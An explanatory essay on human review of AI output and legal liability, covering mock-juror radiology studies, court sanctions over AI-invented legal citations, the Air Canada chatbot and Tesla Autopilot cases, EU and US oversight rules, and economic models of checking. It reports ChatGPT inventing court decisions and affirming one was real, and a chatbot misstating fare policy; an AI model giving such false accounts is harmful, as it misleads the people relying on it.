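AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results of a 2025 experiment in which Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 mock jurors whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. Of these, 652 judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 judged one who had missed a cancer. The experiment included a group without AI. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

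| What jurors read about the AI | Was the AI right? | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI used | – | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | No | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the abnormality, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | No | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | Yes | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | Yes | 48.8% | 73.1% |

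The second and third rows most closely match the head-scan case, because the software was wrong and the radiologist agreed with it. When no error rate was given, the software's mistake did little to protect the radiologist. The fall from 56.3 to 50 per cent could easily be due to chance, and the fall in the cancer case was even smaller.

In the last two rows, the radiologist overruled correct advice. For the brain bleed, this raised the share siding with the patient by almost 17 points over using no AI. Having the software therefore hurt the radiologist's legal position when the correct advice was overruled, and hardly helped when the software was wrong.

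Telling jurors the error rate cut the share siding with the patient by 16 points when the software had missed the bleed and by 24 points when it had found the bleed. In the cancer case, the reductions were only about 7 and 6 points. The researchers suggest that jurors may have seen the two conditions and their outcomes as differing in severity.

Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it doesn't. This makes sense when half the flags are false alarms, but less so when only 1 per cent of the software's "clear" results are wrong, because that figure makes the software look very reliable. Jurors may instead have thought that a bleed must be hard to see if such good software had missed it. Researchers could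 test the two explanations by varying the error rate. A higher rate should help the radiologist more if Bernstein is right, whereas a lower rate should help more if jurors are inferring how hard the bleed was to see.

Lawyers could also influence jurors by choosing which of two accurate error rates to present. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the software raises no false alarms but misses 25 of 500 bleeds. The patient's lawyer can say that it misses one bleed in 20, while the radiologist's lawyer can say that only 25 of its 9,525 "clear" results, or one in 381, are wrong.

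The share of flags that are false alarms depends on how common bleeds are among a hospital's scans, as well as on the software. Suppose a different program also finds 95 per cent of bleeds but wrongly flags 5 per cent of scans without one. Half of its flags are false alarms in a hospital where one scan in 20 shows a bleed, but only about 17 per cent are in a hospital where one scan in five does. A radiologist who ignored a correct flag could therefore have a better defence in one hospital than in another that uses the same software.

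### Reading the scan twice

The order of work also affects how jurors judge a radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which 282 mock jurors read about a patient with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a bleed, but the radiologist saw none. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

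*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the study, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (about 75 per cent) found a breach of the duty of care when they read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Among jurors who instead read that the radiologist had looked once before seeing the result and again afterwards, 74 of 140 (about 53 per cent) found a breach.

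The radiologist in both versions ignored correct advice, so the experiment does not show how jurors would treat someone who read a scan twice and accepted a wrong "clear". The second radiologist also both read the scan twice and formed a view before seeing the AI's result, so the experiment does not show which of these affected jurors. If forming a view first is what impresses jurors, a hospital could get much of the benefit by delaying the AI's result, without paying for a second full reading.

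Lawton and colleagues had argued that deciding before consulting the AI solves the clinician's problem only if the AI then agrees. The mock jurors were more forgiving, although about half still found against the radiologist. They also gave the radiologist credit for deciding first, which had not helped this patient because the radiologist missed the bleed both times.

Baird warns that the risk of being sued discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. Juries see only the disagreements that went wrong, because a radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm spares the patient further treatment, and nobody sues. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they were concerned about legal vulnerability when they overrode the tool.

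### A signature on invented cases

In March 2023 the New York lawyer Peter LoDuca filed a document for a client who said that a serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight. LoDuca's colleague Steven Schwartz had researched it with ChatGPT, which invented several of the court decisions cited in the document. LoDuca checked the style and grammar but read none of the decisions. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years, and signed the document under penalty of perjury.

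In *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), Judge Castel of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. They were jointly and severally liable, so the court could collect the full sum from any of them. The money went to the court because Avianca had not asked for its legal costs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a party to the case.

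Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He faulted the lawyers for failing to check its output and then standing by it. Under federal rules, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. Because the court had raised the matter itself, Castel also had to find bad faith, which is more than carelessness.

The judge assessed each lawyer separately. LoDuca had made no inquiry, although he knew Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. He also lied about going on holiday to get more time. Schwartz had looked for one of the decisions, failed to find it and kept quiet. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the decision was real and received the answer that it was. Sloppy research alone would have been unreasonable but not bad faith. The firm was liable because the rules make firms responsible for their lawyers unless there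 are exceptional circumstances.

Castel added that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first questioned the decisions. Much of the blame was therefore for what they did after others had found the error.

### Who should have checked

The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two English cases in which several people could have caught the errors. In the first, a trainee barrister cited five non-existent decisions in a homeless man's claim for housing. She was working for a law centre, whose staff did not usually check the cases barristers cited. She denied using AI, and the court never established where the citations came from. It thought she had either invented them deliberately or used AI and was lying about it.

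An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each for wasted legal costs. The High Court then considered what each person had known and done:

- It referred the barrister to her regulator. It could have started proceedings for contempt of court but chose not to, partly because proceedings against her alone could not examine the people who had trained and supervised her.
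- It referred the supervising solicitor to his regulator, mainly because he had responded inadequately after the council told him that the cases did not exist. It also questioned whether he had checked that the barrister was competent to do the work.
- It cleared the paralegal, who had passed every concern to the solicitor or the barrister and followed the solicitor's instructions.

In the second case, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI and other online tools. Of the 45 citations given to the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and held that lawyers must check AI research even when somebody else has done it, just as they must check a trainee's work. It did not refer a barrister who had seen the documents but had not pointed out the false citations, because he had advised against the application and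 had not put the material before the court.

The judges also called on managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures against the misuse of AI, and warned that courts would ask at future hearings whether they had done so. This is close to the philosophical idea that whoever sets up a check bears some responsibility for whether it works.

US courts applied similar reasoning in 2026. Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, fined the managing partner of a California firm over a junior lawyer's AI-assisted brief, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff* (2026). A New York appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500 to a fund that protects clients, Loudon (2026) reports. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (2026), a judge of the New York Supreme Court in Suffolk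 County summoned the law firm's managing or supervising lawyer to the hearing along with the brief's author. The judge explained supervisors' duties but concluded that no disciplinary investigation was warranted, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

A California appeals court fined a lawyer $1,500 and held that lawyers must personally verify the authorities they cite and cannot delegate this duty, according to the Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026). The federal Sixth Circuit imposed a much heavier penalty in March 2026, making two lawyers jointly liable for their opponents' legal fees in three appeals. Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* calls these the highest sanctions its authors had seen for such errors. The Sixth Circuit reasoned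 that a lawyer should know a case is hopeless if the only authority for it does not exist.

Courts do not always fine lawyers who break the duty to check. A Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors. In Pennsylvania, one lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, while another had to share his firm's new AI policy with other lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

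Clients can also lose when their lawyer misses an error, including one made by the other side. The ABA Journal describes a California dispute over a pet dog in which one party's lawyer cited two fake cases. The opposing lawyer did not notice and repeated them in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals court agreed that the judge was wrong to rely on them, but held that the opposing party had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had not objected.

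These rulings are a limited guide to how a court would treat the radiologist. Lawyers have little excuse for failing to check a citation, because looking one up takes minutes, but even a careful radiologist may not see a thin bleed. An injured patient must also prove that the radiologist's breach caused harm, while a court can punish a lawyer for breaching a duty to the court even if the false citation changed nothing.

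### When nobody stands between the AI and the customer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), no professional had the job of checking the AI. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. This was wrong, as another page of the site showed, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

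The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal rejected what it understood to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers.

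The tribunal followed the usual steps of a negligence claim. It found that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

The airline, as the deployer, therefore paid the full damages. Adding a human reviewer would have given it an employee to blame but would not necessarily have protected it, since it would normally be vicariously liable for an employee's carelessness.

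### A verdict in percentages

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between a driver and the company that built the driver-assistance system he was supposed to supervise. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

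Autopilot steers the car rather than just advising the driver, but the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had looked away and was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that the system was defective, that Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

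In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the compensation. Under joint and several liability, which the *Mata* ruling imposed, the plaintiffs could have sought the whole $129 million from Tesla. The punitive damages affected the size of the verdict against Tesla much more than the fault percentages did. The jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the fault, but the verdict against Tesla was far larger than his share of the compensation.

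In the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. A civil jury could hold both the driver and the company responsible, and McGee's obvious carelessness did not excuse Tesla. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. A jury's division of fault does not bind other courts.

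## Rules that require a human check

Courts decide after a harm whether somebody should have checked the AI's work, but legislators have started to require the check in advance. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, though in less detail than the European Union does. Most of the main rules bind the developer or the deployer, and few bind the human reviewer.

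### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Most AI medical devices, including software for diagnostic imaging, belong to this second group, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

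Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) cites draft guidelines in which the European Commission confirms that a system stays high-risk even if people are involved in the decision. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* summarises the reasoning, which is that a reviewer does not change what the system is for. The law requires high-risk systems to have a reviewer, so leaving the final decision to a person does not remove a system from that class.

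The developer has to make the check possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, particularly if the system gives recommendations for human decisions;
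- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

A developer can build safeguards into the product or specify ones for the deployer to carry out. For example, the developer could make the head-scan software hide its result until the radiologist has entered a finding, or use the manual to instruct radiologists to read each scan before looking at the result. The second option is cheaper for the developer and much easier for a busy department to ignore. Article 14 requires a specific kind of check only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

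The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, which here is the hospital. The hospital must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system. A hospital that puts its own brand on the software takes on the developer's duties too.

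Neither article requires the radiologist to catch any particular error, so the signature alone can't show that anyone has complied. It shows that someone with the authority to reject the verdict approved the report. An inspector would also need to know whether the developer had disclosed the software's weakness with thin bleeds and whether the hospital had trained its radiologists to look for them. Two minutes per scan might count as too little support, but Article 26 doesn't mention time and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that organisations tend to point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough.

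Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides responsibility for it. The developer must enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where the developer does not control the rota or the queue. A warning on the screen could arguably satisfy the Act's wording, but awareness may not achieve much. The trained doctors in the Pakistan trial still scored much lower when the advice was flawed.

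### Duties that have not started

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They will apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027 because the technical standards for showing compliance, and the national bodies to assess it, were not ready.

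Older products have even longer to comply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that developers who lawfully sold a model before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, provided the design doesn't change significantly. Head-scan software already on sale in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years, and a hospital that used it would have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

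Medical devices may also leave most of the AI Act before these duties begin. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where very few provisions apply, as Hogan Lovells describes. The July 2026 amendment kept them in, but it allows the Commission to limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026. On the same day the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. (Its members have a commercial interest in testing such devices.)

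One relevant duty has applied since February 2025. Organisations that develop or use AI originally had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently well. The July amendment weakened this duty, and they now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even in these cases, people can generally demand human intervention and contest the result.

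Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 doesn't apply if a person really makes the decision, so an organisation has a reason to add a reviewer at the end of an automated process. In their guidelines, European data protection authorities have tried to prevent token reviews by requiring meaningful involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency, and the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but would not disclose how much weight it gave each factor, and it argued that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

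The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise the applicant could be left unprotected, since SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. The ruling therefore makes the company that calculates a score answerable under Article 22, even though an employee of another company formally makes the decision.

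It is uncertain whether this reasoning extends to the head scan, because a hospital that runs the software itself does not receive a score from another organisation, as a bank does. If a court did apply the ruling, it could not decide on the signature alone and would have to ask how strongly the radiologist had relied on the software's verdict.

The rate of agreement would be poor evidence of whether the radiologist reviewed the scans independently. In the invented example, the radiologist accepts 9,515 of the software's 9,525 "clear" verdicts, or 99.9 per cent. But someone who read every scan independently and found 90 per cent of the missed bleeds would still agree about 99.8 per cent of the time, because the software's "clear" verdicts are nearly always right. Better evidence would be whether the radiologist opened the images, for how long, and whether they did so before or after seeing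 the verdict. If the decision counted as automated, the hospital would generally need the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, because Article 22 is stricter about health data.

### Software that a professional can check

In the United States, a professional's ability to check software can exempt the software from regulation. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device, so its developer doesn't need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software has to meet four conditions:

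1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

In its guidance, the FDA advises developers to meet the last condition by describing in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in tests. In 2022 the FDA cited automation bias as a reason to exclude software that supports urgent decisions or gives a single recommendation instead of several options. It relaxed the second restriction in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically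 appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The test depends on whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation, so a doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading the explanation does not turn the software into a device. Offering several options does not necessarily help doctors catch errors, since the radiologists whom Spitzer and colleagues tested seemed to follow GPT-4's errors more often when they saw a ranked list.

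The head-scan software analyses images, so it fails the first condition and the FDA regulates it as a device, however easily a radiologist can check its output. One FDA category covers software that moves urgent scans up the queue. By definition, such software cannot remove a scan from the queue, and it works alongside "the standard of care, which remains the default option for all cases". A radiologist therefore still has to read the unflagged scans in the usual way. The head-scan software goes further by reporting scans as clear, so this category would not cover it. Whichever category applied, the developer would have to satisfy the FDA before the sale, and a radiologist's signature on a later report would not affect that requirement.

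### Decisions reserved for clinicians

Some US states regulate the decision itself. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to process requests for treatment, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the patient's medical history and the requesting clinician's recommendation. The law would protect the head-scan patient if an insurer's software advised against paying for a second scan, but it does not cover the radiologist's report.

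Texas Senate Bill 1188 puts a duty directly on the reviewer, unlike Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act. Since September 2025, it has allowed health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI, in line with the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI.

As worded, though, the Texas rule requires a review of the *record*. If the software drafts a report that finds no bleeding, a radiologist who reads and signs the draft has arguably reviewed the record without looking at the images. The medical board's standards may require more, and the ordinary duty of care does, so a radiologist might satisfy the AI rule and still be negligent.

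### The case against requiring a person

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules that require a human check can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Policymakers assume they can, so the promise of a human check makes flawed algorithms look acceptable.

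Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a risk score that is too inaccurate to decide cases by itself. Critics object, and the agency promises that a caseworker will review each score. The objection loses its force, even if the caseworker rarely corrects mistakes. When a family is wrongly refused help, the agency can blame the caseworker instead of the score or the managers who bought it.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

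The experiments on missed errors support Green's doubts about reviewers. The argument about flawed algorithms fits the head scan less well, because in the invented example the software alone misses fewer bleeds than the radiologist alone. If the hospital had to prove that its radiologists catch most of the software's errors, it would fail, because they catch only 40 per cent. It might then give up the software and miss 50 bleeds instead of 15. A better rule would require evidence that the whole arrangement is safer than the realistic alternatives, including one in which radiologists have more time or see the software's verdict later. The welfare agency would find that much harder to show, because its score was never good enough.

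### What a reasonable check would cost

Htin makes a similar argument about negligence law in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published in 2026 in the online digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Htin argues that laws such as the AI Act require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee the system. If nobody can do this reliably, the law in effect gives reviewers a task at which they will fail.

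Htin analyses the problem with a formula that Judge Learned Hand made famous in US negligence law. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Htin argues that courts can't apply this to AI because nobody has defined *B*. If software detects patterns that a human can't see, checking it is impossible and the burden approaches infinity. Courts may then fall back on hindsight and assume that somebody was careless because somebody was hurt.

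The burden is easier to define for the head scan, since a radiologist can see most bleeds. Suppose the hospital could have every scan marked "clear" read independently. At $150 an hour, the 794 hours of extra reading per 10,000 scans would cost roughly $119,000. What it would gain depends on why radiologists currently catch only 10 of the 25 missed bleeds:

| Bleeds an independent reading would find, out of 25 | Extra bleeds found | Cost per extra bleed found |
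|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent, because the verdict had misled the radiologist | 12 or 13 | About $9,500 |
| 50 per cent, because these bleeds are hard to see | 2 or 3 | About $48,000 |

Under the formula, the hospital would be negligent if the average loss from a missed bleed exceeded the figure in the last column. *P* here is the reduction in risk that the precaution would bring, because that is what matters when deciding whether to take it. Many thin bleeds heal by themselves while a few cause lasting disability, so the average loss could plausibly be above or below either figure. A court would need to know how much the software's result influences radiologists, which few hospitals have measured.

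Htin would treat a deployer as negligent if it put a person in charge of a high-stakes system without designing the job around human abilities. For example, reviewers might have to record their own reasoning before seeing the AI's result, and the system would have to show when it was uncertain. Reviewers would also have to practise on cases where the AI fails. Htin points out that US railway regulations already require training on the limits of automated train control. The developer would have to show that its system is robust, and both developer and deployer would have to monitor it after release.

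The list gives courts specific steps to look for, and it would protect a radiologist whose hospital had skipped them. But the evidence for the steps is uneven. One step is practising on AI failures, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that training leaves much of the problem unsolved. Htin would also treat it as a breach to use an opaque system in a high-stakes setting without tools that highlight the data behind a result. Some kinds of explanation seem to make reviewers follow errors more often, so a court that required such tools could do harm.

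### Conditions under which a check can work

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more hopeful than Green. They argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively if four conditions hold, and these translate fairly easily to the radiologist:

| Condition | What it could mean for the radiologist | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough causal power over the system and its effects | Rejecting the verdict keeps the patient in hospital | The manager discourages overrides |
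| Access to the relevant information | The images, and the software's known weaknesses | The developer doesn't disclose that it misses thin bleeds |
| Self-control | Enough time and rest to read attentively | Two minutes per scan at the end of a long shift |
| Intentions that fit the role | Wanting to find the software's errors | Pay that rewards only speed |

A radiologist's signature is evidence, at most, that they had the power to reject the AI system's verdict. Without the time or information to know when to reject it, they are a reviewer in name only. Baum and colleagues similarly distinguish a role that someone carries out from one that the organisation has only assigned.

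Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It can do this in three increasingly demanding ways. The human can take over when the AI fails, can detect and correct its errors, or can work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Judged only by missed bleeds, the invented hospital reaches the most demanding level, yet its radiologist lets through 60 per cent of the software's errors. A regulator would approve of this arrangement if it looked only at overall results, but might not if it looked only at error detection.

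Gaube and colleagues also raise the possibility that the signing radiologist isn't the overseer. In their example of software that looks for bleeds on head scans, the radiologist who reads the scans with the tool is a user, and the overseers are a senior radiologist who audits the decisions and safety officers who watch for a decline in the software's performance. Elsewhere, though, Gaube and colleagues count a radiologist's correction of an AI-written report for one patient as "real-time" oversight, and recommend adding people who look for patterns across many cases and people who enforce the rules.

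If regulators took the first view, a hospital couldn't satisfy Article 26 by pointing to the signature. It would still have to assign someone to oversee the radiologist and the software together. This would make sense in a hospital, because a radiologist who sees one scan at a time can't notice that the software keeps missing the same kind of bleed. The patient whose bleed was missed would benefit only if the audit happened soon enough for the hospital to call them back.

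### Testing whether the check works

A regulator can test the software on scans with known answers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* explains why the same approach fails for Article 14. Whether oversight is effective depends on the reviewers and their workplace as well as on the product. A regulator could use a checklist, which is cheap but may be a poor measure of effectiveness, or run experiments with real reviewers, which cost far more and may produce results that don't apply at another hospital. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test.

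The head-scan case would do well on a checklist because the radiologist is qualified, has completed the training, can override the software and has signed the report. Someone using the checklist still wouldn't know whether the radiologist catches 10 or 22 of the software's 25 errors.

Counting errors in routine work would take a long time. At 40 scans per shift, a radiologist needs 250 shifts to read 10,000 scans, and the hospital would have to follow up every patient to find all 25 wrong verdicts among them. Even then, if the radiologist caught 10 of the 25, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 61 per cent. To estimate it to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital would need more than 90 wrong verdicts.

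It could add these as test scans with known bleeds. But if it mixed 92 of them into the same 10,000 scans, radiologists would see wrong verdicts almost five times as often as before, and might check more carefully than they do in ordinary work. The result would also apply only to that version of the software and that rota, so a new release or a heavier workload would be a reason to repeat the test.

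## Rules that decide who pays

Liability rules decide who compensates the patient and affect how carefully people work beforehand. Someone who would lose nothing by missing an error has little financial reason to look for one. Economists compare the rules by asking what each party would do if it weighed only its own costs.

### When a check is worth making

A reviewer who thinks only about money will check a piece of advice when

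*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss the reviewer would bear if the error got through, and *c* the cost of checking. Suppose the advice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a check finds 80 per cent of errors, the loss is $10,000 and a check costs $100. Checking then saves the reviewer $160 on average, so the reviewer does it. If somebody else bears half of the loss, it saves the reviewer only $80, and the reviewer accepts the advice unchecked.

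This is Learned Hand's formula from the reviewer's side, except that the reviewer counts only their own part of the loss, while Hand's *L* is the whole loss, whoever suffers it. For example, a radiologist whose hospital pays the damages may bear only the investigation, the distress and the harm to their reputation.

Better software also makes checking less worthwhile. If the advice were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, a $100 check would save $80 on average, even for a reviewer who bore the full $10,000 loss. If the patient stands to lose no more than that $10,000, the check would be a waste of money for everyone.

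Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar condition for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. The person accepts when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a person working alone would be right 90 per cent of the time and the AI is right 85 per cent of the time. Working out the answer takes effort worth $1, and the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong add up to $10. The effort is a tenth of that total, so the person is better off accepting the AI's answer whenever its accuracy is above 80 per cent, 10 points below their own. They therefore accept the less accurate answer, even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is.

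Holstein and colleagues tried to correct this with bonuses. They asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted images with AI advice. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. The others earned 3 pence, plus a bonus for each image they classified correctly themselves. A 6-pence bonus that applied only where the AI's confidence was low reduced overreliance and improved the results. A 3-pence bonus on every image led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. The same could happen in a hospital that rewards radiologists for working without the software.

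### Why splitting the loss can fail

Courts often divide a loss between the parties, as the jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) why sharing a result can weaken everyone's effort. He considered people who produce something together and cannot observe how hard the others work. Each bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit. If the shares add up to exactly the whole benefit, no division gives everyone enough reason to make the right effort. The same reasoning applies to a shared loss.

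Suppose the developer in the example can also take care by testing the system more. The extra testing costs $25 per case and lowers the share of wrong advice from 4 per cent to 2 per cent.

| Who takes care | Cost of care per case | Average loss per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Reviewer only | $100 | $80 | $180 |
| Developer only | $25 | $200 | $225 |
| Both | $125 | $40 | $165 |

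The total is lowest when both take care. If the developer tests, the reviewer's $100 check saves $160, so the reviewer will check only if they bear more than 62.5 per cent of any loss. If the reviewer checks, the developer's $25 of testing saves $40, so the developer will test only if they also bear more than 62.5 per cent. They can't both bear that much of the same loss. With an even split, one of them takes care and the other relies on it.

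Holmström's theorem concerns effort that people can adjust gradually. When each precaution is either taken or not, splitting the loss can work if both precautions are cheap enough, for instance if the check cost $60 and the testing $15.

Holmström proposed bringing in an outsider so that the parties' shares no longer had to add up to the whole. A regulator could collect the full $10,000 from each party, give the patient $10,000 and keep the rest. Damages rarely work this way, though a fine on top of them has a similar effect.

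A negligence standard can avoid the problem without an outsider, because a party that took enough care pays nothing. Suppose courts treat skipping the check or the testing as negligent. If the developer has tested, a reviewer who skips the check bears the whole average loss of $200, which is more than the $100 the check costs. If the reviewer checks, a developer who skips the testing bears an average loss of $80, which is more than the $25 the testing costs. So each has a reason to take care as long as the other does. When both do, the patient bears the remaining $40 because nobody was negligent.

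The standard also works only if courts can tell who took care. They can fairly easily find out whether a developer tested its product, but they can learn little from a signed report about how carefully the radiologist looked at the image.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, warns that a party that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing harm. It argues that current law has this flaw because it exposes the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. In the example, a developer who faced no liability would skip the testing, and the average total cost would rise from $165 to $180.

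### Who should pay for a hallucination

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, build a fuller model of the choice between the expert and the developer. A hallucination is a plausible but false output from a generative AI system. The model makes these assumptions:

- An expert, such as a surgeon, chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is worth more to the expert but sometimes harms a third party, such as a patient.
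- An AI advises on the choice. Its advice is right when it is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates, so an AI that hallucinates 20 per cent of the time is right 90 per cent of the time.
- The expert can pay to check the advice. A check exposes some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.
- A bad result damages the expert's reputation, whoever pays the compensation.
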